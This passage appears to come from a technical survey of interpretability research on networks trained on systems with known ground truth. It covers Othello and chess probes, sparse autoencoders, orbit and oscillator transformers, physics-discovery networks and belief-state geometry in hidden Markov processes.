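The same study measures how much of the board a probe could get right without any knowledge of flips. For each square, its baselines receive facts about the moves, such as whether anyone has played there, which player did, and how long ago. The fullest baseline is equivalent to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. A probe's accuracy is evidence about whether the network computes flips only if it beats this baseline. The results still supported the claim that the network has a world model, most strongly for the "mine" and "yours" labels.

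Separate probes for the 64 squares also do not capture what the squares have in common. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and disc labels as separate concepts. Its probe has one vector for each square and one for each label, and a shared map from the activations combines them. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) built a probe of this kind that reached 99.2% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 99.4% and 98,304 parameters for separate linear probes. The network therefore seems to store "mine" in a related way on different squares, which 64 independent classifiers would not show.

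### Sparse autoencoders on Othello and chess

The probes above needed labels for every square. Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, and a board game can be used to check which features they find. The first result, in *Research Report* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), was poor, with only 9 of 180 board-state features found in an Othello model. In the discussion below the post, one author described this as a single demonstration that the method may miss most of the interesting features. One commenter predicted that combinations of features might still classify the board well.

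The sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn features for combinations of facts. Suppose a network represents two facts, A and B, as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are true. An autoencoder with one feature for each fact must activate both with strength 1, so the penalty applies to a sum of 2. A single feature for "A and B together" points along the diagonal and needs strength √2, about 1.41. If the two facts often occur together, the penalty favours the combined feature, although neither fact then has a clean feature of its own.

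In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess model with the same architecture. The chess model had learned from 16 million human games in standard notation, and 99.8% of its predicted moves were legal. For each of the two games, they defined yes/no properties of the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3", with 768 for chess (twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello.

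Their coverage metric looks for a single feature that matches each property. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the property holds when the feature is on) with recall (how often the feature is on when the property holds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Coverage is the best F1 that any single feature achieves for a property, averaged over all properties. A feature that fires only when there is a knight on f3 and a bishop on g2 has perfect precision for the knight. But if it fires in only 30% of the positions with a knight on f3, its F1 is 0.46.

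Board reconstruction gives credit to features that predict properties of the board with high precision. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find every property that each feature predicts with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they filled in the board from whichever features were on and scored the result with F1.

| Score | Autoencoder on a network with random weights | Best autoencoder on the trained network | Linear probe on the trained network |
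|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Together, the autoencoders' features encoded most of the board state, but few of them matched a single square, roughly as the commenter had predicted.

The Othello coverage of 0.52 in the table may be too low. Cao and colleagues point out that the published scoring code divides by 192 properties (64 squares with three states each) although it masks the 64 for empty squares, so the highest possible score is 128/192 = 0.667. If that ceiling applies to the 0.52, the corrected value would be about 0.78. But the linear probe's 0.99 is above the ceiling, so Karvonen and colleagues cannot have scored it the same way, and the two Othello coverage figures may not be comparable.

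The scores also depend heavily on the choice of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs with similar sparsity and found reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. Knowing the true board lets analysts tell good autoencoders from bad ones more reliably than standard measures that need no labels. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on such measures, but the larger ones recovered more of the board.

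Some chess features represented more than the position of a single piece. One responded when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board, and another responded to moves that answer a check by creating a pin. These are closer to what people hope to extract from an unfamiliar model, but Karvonen and colleagues found them using a list of strategic properties based on their own knowledge of chess. They acknowledge that the list may omit concepts the model uses. They avoided the problem of relative colour by collecting activations only just before white's moves, so that "white" always meant "mine". Without the result about linear probes, they might have scored good features as bad ones.

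*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) favors autoencoders more firmly, arguing that they give more robust insight into how features combine, while linear probes mainly detect what helps with classification. It describes the early layers of an Othello model as representing fixed facts, such as the edges of the board, and deeper layers as representing changes to the discs. Its preference for autoencoders is consistent with the table, where probes do better at the narrower task of reading out a square the analyst has already named.

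### Local rules or a whole board

A network could predict legal moves with a large collection of local rules and no general understanding of the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which Lin and colleagues had found earlier. One neuron fires when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. The rule does not depend on whose discs were on B4 and C4, or on whether D4 holds a disc. If D4 is empty, the move must have been legal because of some other line, and it flipped nothing in this row. Other parts of the network would then have to correct the mistake.

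Local rules are enough to determine which moves are legal in Othello. For example, a move to A1 is legal if A1 is empty, B1 holds an opponent's disc and C1 holds one of the player's own. Counting every playable square, every direction and every possible number of trapped discs gives 960 such patterns, and a move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present. Each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 MLP neurons, enough for one per pattern.

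Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the true board, the latest move and the discs that the move flipped. Each tree had a maximum depth of four. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (counting from 0), the tree explained more than 70% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The network still predicted legal moves well when the team replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation.

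They also tested individual patterns. For each playable square, they chose a three-square pattern that makes a move there legal and set the neurons matching that pattern to zero. They then compared positions where this pattern made the move legal with positions where a different one did. The move's probability dropped by an average of 0.057 in the first case and 0.031 in the second. On 48 squares away from the centre, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions with the pattern and 8% of the others.

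So the neurons help to implement the patterns, but the network usually still gave the move a substantial probability without them. Some of what the neurons don't account for probably lies in patterns that the trees could not express. For example, a line with three trapped discs involves five squares, and a tree that asks four questions cannot check them all. Singh and colleagues also mention flip circuits, found by another researcher, that pass changes of ownership from move to move and do not work by rules of this kind.

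These neurons take "mine", "yours" and "empty" as their inputs, so the model can use local rules and still have an internal board. The earlier layers mostly build the board, and layers 5 and 6 mostly compute legal moves from it.

It is less clear whether the network tracks the whole board. Training scores only its prediction of the next move, so it does not directly reward tracking discs that don't affect that move. Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network may not track the whole board late in the game. From about move 30 on, it often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes first read the whole board correctly. This was still true when they required the probes to be correct only on the squares that made the moves legal. The probes also became less accurate towards the end, when most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves and a cruder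 method may be enough to predict them.

Nanda and colleagues followed up on their own finding by editing the network's representation of the board in late positions. Errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still used that representation there, perhaps alongside a simpler method. But scoring an edit by legal moves can only show that the network uses the squares that affect legal moves. The inductive bias probe addresses this by training a model on new tasks and checking which inputs it then treats alike. Researchers have also applied this probe to simulated physical systems.

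High accuracy per square can overstate how often a probe recovers the whole board. If a probe gets each square right 99.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right in about 77% of positions. Real errors probably cluster, which would raise that share.

The training data matter as well. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which an Othello-GPT trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can predict legal moves and yield an accurate board while mostly memorising typical sequences. However, the championship network in Li and colleagues' experiments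 was already visibly worse, with illegal predictions in 5.17% of positions and error rates of at least 9.4% for nonlinear probes, so its failures are a reason to distrust moderately good scores more than near-perfect ones.

### Several rule sets in one network

Language models learn from text that follows many different systems of rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, built a small version of this situation by training networks on two variants of Othello at once. In their framework a game consists of a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how each move changes the board. They compared ordinary Othello with three variants:

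- *NoMidFlip* flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line, so it matches Othello until a move traps three or more.
- *DelFlank* lets players move next to any disc of their own colour, and it removes trapped discs from the board.
- *Iago* is ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares.

The networks had the same size as Othello-GPT and learned from 20 million games of each type. Chawla and colleagues scored them with

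α = 1 − KL(*P*‖*Q*) / KL(*P*‖*U*),

where *P* is the correct distribution over next moves, *Q* is the network's, *U* is uniform guessing, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a uniform guesser 0. Every network scored above 0.98 on every game it had learned.

The networks represented the board in much the same way for each game. Probe directions for Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers. For Othello and DelFlank it was about 0.67, but editing a DelFlank board with the Othello probe worked nearly as well as using DelFlank's own. For Othello and Iago it was 0.03, which is what random directions would give. Rotating one set of directions to best match the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. The network had therefore learned essentially the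 same board twice, in two orientations.

Some openings are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. To predict well on these, a network has to estimate which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues traced this estimate to a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 that responds almost only to squares where the two games disagree. They tested the circuit on openings that could have come from either game, measuring how the network split probability between moves legal only in Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Othello's share was initially 0.48. Pushing the circuit towards Othello raised the share to 0.68, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. A similar push on another attention head in the same layer had no effect.

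When Chawla and colleagues disabled this circuit, the total probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964. The probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, but only to just over 1%. An analyst who checked overall accuracy, or tested only positions where the games agree, would have little reason to suspect that the network contained two sets of rules.

Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games to remain consistent with Othello at move 10. On sequences that are legal in both games, the Othello probe was right for 99% of squares and the DelFlank probe for only 67%, although the DelFlank probe did well on ordinary DelFlank games. The network evidently represented the Othello board on these shared sequences and tracked the DelFlank board less accurately. A probe's accuracy on typical games therefore does not guarantee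 that the network maintains the same board on unusual ones. The study covers only pairs of games in equal proportions and a single size of network, so it does not show how a model would handle dozens of rule sets or a rare one.

### Looking for broken rules

Othello-GPT's most probable move is almost always legal, but the model sometimes makes illegal moves when it plays whole games by sampling from its predictions. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games, and 885 were legal throughout, which works out to about one illegal move in 500 moves. They sorted the illegal moves into three classes: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that flip no discs, and moves that would have been legal for the other player.

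A linear probe on the activations separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. The training examples came in sets that shared all the earlier moves and differed only in the latest one. A probe that also classified the type of violation was 78% accurate and did worst on moves to occupied squares. The weakness on occupied squares is surprising because earlier probes could already identify the empty squares after the first layer's attention.

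Their other detector does not need examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation vector *z* travels at each move,

*d* = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖,

and compares this with the usual distance for that stage of a legal game. The sign of a violation is a run of shorter steps than usual, so the detector compares the four steps beginning at the suspect move with the four before it. Its AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.68 over all violations. It was about 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. Measuring the distance between the features of a sparse autoencoder, rather than between raw activations, raised the overall figure to 0.75 with the best of eight designs.

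These scores are above chance but far from useful for catching real mistakes. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose for raw activations, the detector caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones. If one move in 500 is illegal, among 10,000 moves it would catch about 13 of the 20 illegal ones and raise more than 3,000 false alarms. The improvement from autoencoders depends on known answers, because Cao and colleagues could identify the best of the eight designs only by scoring them on moves they had already labelled legal or illegal.

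## Simulated physical systems with known laws

Some laws of physics are even shorter than the rules of Othello. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Researchers can simulate any number of systems that obey such a law exactly, train a network on the motion, and compare what an analyst extracts with the formula. They can also change the law. Remembering school physics is little help when the simulated force falls off as 1/*r*, and some testbeds ask AI agents to find altered laws by running experiments.

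In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found rules that predict planetary motion accurately but don't explain it: planets move on ellipses with the sun at one focus, and the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Newton later derived both rules from his laws of motion and gravitation. A network that predicts orbits might have learned something like Kepler's rules or something like Newton's laws.

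### How an ellipse predicts an orbit

Suppose the sun is at (0, 0) and an astronomer sees a planet at (2, 0), then at (0, 3.2), and then at (−3, 4), 100 days after the first sighting. Every ellipse with one focus at the sun satisfies

*r* + *Ax* + *By* = *p*,

where *r* is the distance from the sun and the constants *A*, *B* and *p* fix the shape and orientation. The three sightings give three equations:

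2 + 2*A* = *p*,
3.2 + 3.2*B* = *p*,
5 − 3*A* + 4*B* = *p*.

The solution is *A* = 0.6, *B* = 0 and *p* = 3.2. The far end of this ellipse is at (−8, 0), since 8 − 0.6 × 8 = 3.2.

The line from the sun to the planet sweeps equal areas in equal times. It swept an area of 9.71 in the first 100 days, and half of the ellipse has an area of 31.42, so the planet will reach (−8, 0) about 324 days after the first sighting.

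This calculation doesn't use forces, so the astronomer can't use it to predict how a comet would move between two stars, or what would happen if the sun lost half its mass. The astronomer also can't use it to work out how hard the sun pulls on a planet, because a planet ten times as heavy would follow practically the same path even though the sun would pull it ten times as hard.

### A transformer trained on orbits

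In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits learns Newton's mechanics. They simulated solar systems of one to ten planets, with orbits between 0.3 and 42 astronomical units in size (one unit is the Earth's distance from the sun). The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another because planets are much lighter than their star. Each planet therefore follows an exact ellipse, and its position at any time can be computed by solving Kepler's equation, as they did. So Kepler's and Newton's descriptions are both true of the training data.

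Each training sequence lists 1,000 positions from one solar system, with the planets interleaved. Observations are a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the other half, and a special token at the start marks the interval. To turn positions into tokens, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

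On solar systems outside its training data, the model's orbit predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the positions. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position, and at 100 steps it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to output the force on each planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly. The team had scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence had length 1, so the planets' unknown masses cannot explain the poor predictions. A simple comparison program predicted the forces well from the true state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), using the two most similar labelled examples.

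The team used symbolic regression, which searches many formulas for a simple one that fits, to find the law implied by the model's predictions. They trained the model on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula in *m*₁, *m*₂ and the distance *r*. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five do not contain *r*. The same search on the comparison program's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

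Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample goes further than the evidence. Each sample consisted of 1,000 points from the predictions of the same fine-tuned model, so the five formulas may just be five bad fits to one function. The result does show that the predictions do not follow *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², although a good fit was available.

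They also ran a small test on three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), whose training data certainly covered gravity. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that these were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a model might fail on it for incidental reasons. Vafa and colleagues use a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which consists of many small tasks. A few examples don't determine the answers for other inputs, so any learner has to extrapolate. The functions it tends to extrapolate to are its inductive bias. If a model has learned a system's states, its extrapolations should depend on those states.

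The investigator first specifies a world model, a map φ from each input *x* to a state φ(*x*). Next, the investigator draws many small datasets *D* whose answers depend only on the state, and trains a fresh copy of the model on each. The result is one prediction function *m*_D per dataset. For yes/no answers and a finite number of states, the probe computes two quantities:

R-IB = P( *m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) ),
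D-IB = 1 − P( *m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′) ).

R-IB measures whether the model gives the same answer for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs in different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 means an uninformative model and 1 means a perfect one.

For example, suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. The move lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both take it to position 2. If the investigator randomly labels each position yes or no, a model that tracks the position will always give the same answer for both lists. A model that always answers yes would also pass this check, but it would fail D-IB.

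Orbits have continuous states, so the probe measures how close two answers are:

*I*(*x*, *x*′) = − min_h E_D[ ℓ( *h*(*m*_D(*x*)), *m*_D(*x*′) ) ].

Here ℓ is a measure of error and *h* is any permitted conversion of one answer into the other. For orbits, *h* leaves the answer unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so *I* is minus the average squared gap between the model's answers to *x* and *x*′. The investigator computes the same quantity, *I*\*, for an oracle that receives the true state. The inductive bias towards the world model is then

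IB(*s*₁, *s*₂) = E[ *I*(*x*, *x*′) | *s*₁ ≤ *I*\*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *s*₂ ],

which the investigator calculates for a series of narrow ranges. If the model extrapolates as the oracle does, *I* matches *I*\* in each range.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit model on 100 datasets of 100 examples, whose answers were linear functions of the state. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The state includes the planet's mass, which its path hardly reveals, so they trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and let it see two answers from each test orbit. This model also did badly, and symbolic regression on the forces it predicted gave *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

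On Othello, training a transformer to predict moves did not improve its scores on the probe. It scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. But pretraining did help with a new task that depends on the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained both models to judge which colour has more discs, the pretrained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%.

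This is partly because the trained model groups boards by their legal next moves. Its D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. This fits the earlier suspicion that Othello networks track only as much of the board as they need. It is also consistent with the editing experiments, because those test what a network uses for the task it was trained on, while the inductive bias probe tests what it uses when learning a new task.

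### Why the force law was missing

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the orbit model's failure to its tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts as a random vector, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. In the trained model that Vafa's team released, they found that the best linear direction in the token vectors explained only 86% of the variance in the true coordinate. Along these directions, a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds of points. A network with coordinates this inaccurate cannot reliably compute the distance *r*, let alone 1/*r*².

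They measured how this depends on the number of bins *V* and the number of training tokens *D* by training small transformers on sine waves. The unexplained share of the variance was roughly

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. In larger runs with 7,000 bins, the gains from more data slowed markedly, and cutting the bins to 128 helped much more than adding data.

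Liu and colleagues then gave the network raw coordinates instead of binned ones. Vafa's team had found that this worked less well, apparently because small errors build up when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. With the right amount of noise, raw coordinates beat tokens at every training set size.

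Even so, the force emerged clearly only when Liu and colleagues also limited how many past positions the network could see. The table shows the share of variance that linear probes explained at the best layer.

| Past positions visible | Force | Parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Newton's mechanics makes two positions enough. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

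**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(previous) + **a** Δ*t*²,

where **a** is the acceleration that the sun causes at the planet's current position. A network that sees only two positions has to supply the last term somehow. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse, as the astronomer did above.

The ellipse-fitting network was also the better predictor over many steps, because averaging over a long history reduces the effect of noise. A team that trained several networks and studied only the most accurate would have chosen the one that represents forces less precisely. This is a problem for microscope AI, which starts from a good predictor.

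The evidence that the short-context network uses forces is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which show only that the quantities they had chosen in advance correlate with the network's activations. They also gave the sun the same gravitational strength in every simulation, so the acceleration depends on position alone. The network never had to infer a mass from the motion, as it would have in Vafa's solar systems.

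### A transformer that learned a known numerical method

Stronger evidence comes from a simpler system. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring. Without friction, its position *x* obeys *x*″ + ω²*x* = 0, where *x*″ is the acceleration and ω sets how fast it oscillates. Each network received a series of positions and velocities at equal time steps and had to predict the next pair. The exact rule for one step is

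*x*(next) = *x* cos ωΔ*t* + (*v*/ω) sin ωΔ*t*,
*v*(next) = *v* cos ωΔ*t* − ω*x* sin ωΔ*t*.

The four coefficients multiplying *x* and *v* form a matrix called the matrix exponential. The network doesn't receive ω or Δ*t*, so it has to infer the coefficients from earlier steps.

Kantamneni and colleagues listed three methods the network might use: the matrix exponential, which is exact, and two standard approximations that work only for short steps. Linear probes could recover the coefficients of all three from the activations, with scores of up to 0.84 for the matrix exponential and about 0.66 for the others. Probing alone would not have ruled out any of the three.

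They next reversed the probes, predicting the activations from each method's coefficients, and put the reconstructed activations into the network. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, and the errors were about ten times smaller than with the other methods. When the team rebuilt the activations for a different Δ*t*, the predictions changed to match.

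Probes for the other two methods scored nearly as well on artificial activations containing only the matrix exponential as on the real network's activations, so the traces of those methods are probably by-products of the matrix exponential. The same control could show how much of a board-game probe's score a rival explanation would account for.

The result holds only for the frictionless case. With friction, the reversed probes explained at most 16% of the variance in the activations, down from 78%, and Kantamneni and colleagues are cautious about how far the finding extends. Their interventions can also fail to detect a method that a network uses. On a warm-up task, multiplying numbers by a hidden factor, only 4 of 25 networks responded fully to changes in the factor, although the networks generalised well.

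### Networks built to show physical quantities

The oscillator study gave velocities to the network and tested methods the researchers already had in mind. In other projects, researchers build their expectations into the network, so that a few of its internal numbers are likely to represent physical quantities.

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) trained SciNet, a network in which one part compresses observations into a few numbers and another answers a question using only those numbers. From the positions of a damped pendulum, SciNet learned to store the frequency and the damping in separate numbers and left the spare ones unused. They chose a training method that favours independent quantities because physicists can usually vary such parameters separately.

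For the solar system, SciNet received simulated weekly angles of the sun and Mars as seen from Earth. It had to compress them into two numbers and predict later angles, and at each time step it could only add a constant to each number. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, so its angle does not grow steadily. But the simulated orbits were circular, so each planet's angle around the sun grew by the same amount every week. SciNet's two numbers were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars around the sun.

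The result depends largely on the restriction on the time step, which rules out almost everything except the angles around the sun. The restriction cannot separate Earth's angle from Mars's, because any mixture of two steadily growing angles also grows steadily. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) relaxed the restriction in the same set-up and let the network learn how its numbers change over time. The learned speeds came out constant, so the data can lead to the same result without that rule. However, the simulated motion was still uniform, unlike motion along real elliptical orbits.

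*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) assumes more about the physics than Iten's team did. Iten's team had deliberately avoided assuming that particles interact in pairs, because some systems might not work that way. Cranmer's graph networks represent each particle as a node. One learned function computes a message for each pair of particles, the network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and another learned function turns the sum into an acceleration. Newton's mechanics has the same form, with forces in place of messages, but nothing requires the network to use forces.

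Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles under several force laws and checked how well the messages matched the true forces. They compared messages with 100 components, messages with as many components as the space has dimensions, and messages with 100 components and a penalty on the size of the components. The table gives the share of variance explained for three of the two-dimensional systems.

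| Force | 100 components | 2 components | 100 with a size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gravity, 1/*r*² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charges, 1/*r*² | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Pairwise structure alone was not enough, because a network with 100 free message components can spread the force across them and still get the sum right. The size penalty worked on gravity but failed completely on charges, even though both forces depend on distance in the same way. An analyst without the true forces would have had no warning of this failure.

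Symbolic regression then turned messages into formulas. For springs with a natural length of 1, it returned, apart from a tiny constant,

1.36Δ*y* + 0.60Δ*x* − (0.60Δ*x* + 1.37Δ*y*)/*r*,

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the distances between two particles along each axis. This is almost exactly (0.60Δ*x* + 1.36Δ*y*)(*r* − 1)/*r*, one component of a force that grows with the stretch *r* − 1. The search did not always succeed, especially where the messages had not become compact.

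*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method to 30 years of motion of the sun, the planets and their larger moons. The positions came from NASA's HORIZONS system, which calculates them from orbital models fitted to observations. Each of the 31 bodies had one adjustable number, and the network divided the sum of a body's messages by this number to get the body's acceleration. The number therefore plays the role of mass in Newton's second law. The researchers also made the message from A to B the exact opposite of the message from B to A, as in Newton's third law.

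The search recovered the force *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² with the right direction, and the formula matched the orbits better than the network it came from. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average, and by 1.6% after the team refitted them using the formula. The errors were largest for bodies that barely affect the motion of others, such as Venus, which has no moon. Their masses have almost no effect on the data, as with the planets in Vafa's simulations.

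Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that this was possible only because they built in the two laws and the symmetry of space. They also supplied the distance as an input and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. That left only the force's dependence on distance and mass to find. This search was much smaller than the one Vafa's transformer faced, but it could still have failed.

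Cranmer and colleagues also tried their method on a question with no known answer: how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe, given the clumps nearby. The resulting formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. When they repeated the process without the densest clumps, the new formula's error on those clumps was 0.089 and the network's was 0.142. Predicting well outside the training range is the best check available here, but a formula can do so without describing the physical cause.

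## Hidden grammars, automata and causal graphs

Researchers can also plant a process that generates text. They choose hidden states, rules for moving between them, and the symbols that each move produces, then run the process to get as many strings as they need. They train a network only on the strings, not on the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Zero-One-Random process, which repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, as in 011010011.

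Two histories are equivalent if every continuation has the same probability after both. The strings determine which histories are equivalent, but they do not fully determine the process, because infinitely many processes can generate the same strings. Recovering the process therefore means grouping equivalent histories into classes and learning how each new symbol leads from one class to another.

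A network can predict the next symbol well without separating all the classes. Suppose an observer starts reading a Zero-One-Random string at an unknown point in the cycle. After 01, the next digit must be the random one, because no other point in the cycle fits. After 10, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has a 50% chance of being 1 after either string. But the digit after that is always 0 after 01, and it is 1 three times out of four after 10.

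Evidence that a network has the right classes can come from its weights, its activations or its outputs.

### Belief states

In a hidden Markov process, the state changes at random, with chances that depend only on the current state. An observer who knows the rules can't see the state but can calculate a probability for each one. This list of probabilities is the belief state. When the symbol *x* arrives, the belief η becomes

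η′ = η*T*ₓ / (η*T*ₓ**1**),

where the entry of the matrix *T*ₓ in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* writes *x* and moves to state *j*. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the new values, so the division makes them sum to 1.

Shai and colleagues ran their main experiment on a process called Mess3, which has three states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). According to its matrices, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then writes the new state's letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A assigns probability 0.85 to A's state and 0.075 to each of the others. If the next letter is B, the observer updates these probabilities as follows.

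| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Belief after the process moves | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Chance that this state writes B | 0.075 | 0.850 | 0.075 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Belief after A and B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The last row is the product divided by its sum, 0.163. Reversing the order of the letters swaps the probabilities for states 1 and 2, so the letter counts alone don't determine them.

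Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 strings can produce form a fractal, which researchers can calculate before training a network. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that histories with nearby beliefs must lead to similar predictions about the whole future.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 strings and recorded its 64 activations at each position in the final layer. They fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, and the match improved during training. The match held when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the map's flexibility did not explain the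 original fit.

However, in Mess3 the belief is a linear function of the next-letter probabilities, so a network that stored only its next prediction would show the same fractal. For a stronger test, Shai and colleagues used a process that writes two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the mapped activations agreed closely with distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) and poorly with distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The beliefs appeared only in all the layers taken together, not in any single layer. The last layer can lack them because it needs only the information for the next digit.

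A recurrent network carries only a fixed set of numbers from one symbol to the next, so it must hold the full belief in those numbers to predict as well as possible. This does not directly follow for a transformer, which can look back at earlier positions. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-digit process perfectly without representing beliefs linearly, so their finding is about what training tends to produce. They did not intervene on the activations or look for a circuit that updates beliefs.

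A control in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) weakens this kind of evidence. Abdullah X trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states until their loss was close to the best possible, then probed them for beliefs. The probes explained 78% to 93% of the variance, but probes on untrained transformers did about as well, as did a baseline that used only the last four symbols. Even random weights mix recent symbols into the activations, and recent symbols determine most of the belief. A high probe score on its own is therefore weak evidence of learning. This result does not contradict the finding that the fractal sharpens during training, because he measured overall accuracy and stopped training early.

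X also tested whether the activations reveal how often each hidden state follows another. He grouped the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a state, and counted the transitions between clusters. The table gives the distance between the resulting frequencies and the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled clusters |
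|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

The clearest process gave the best match, but the untrained network did almost as well on it. Training helped substantially only on the moderately clear process.

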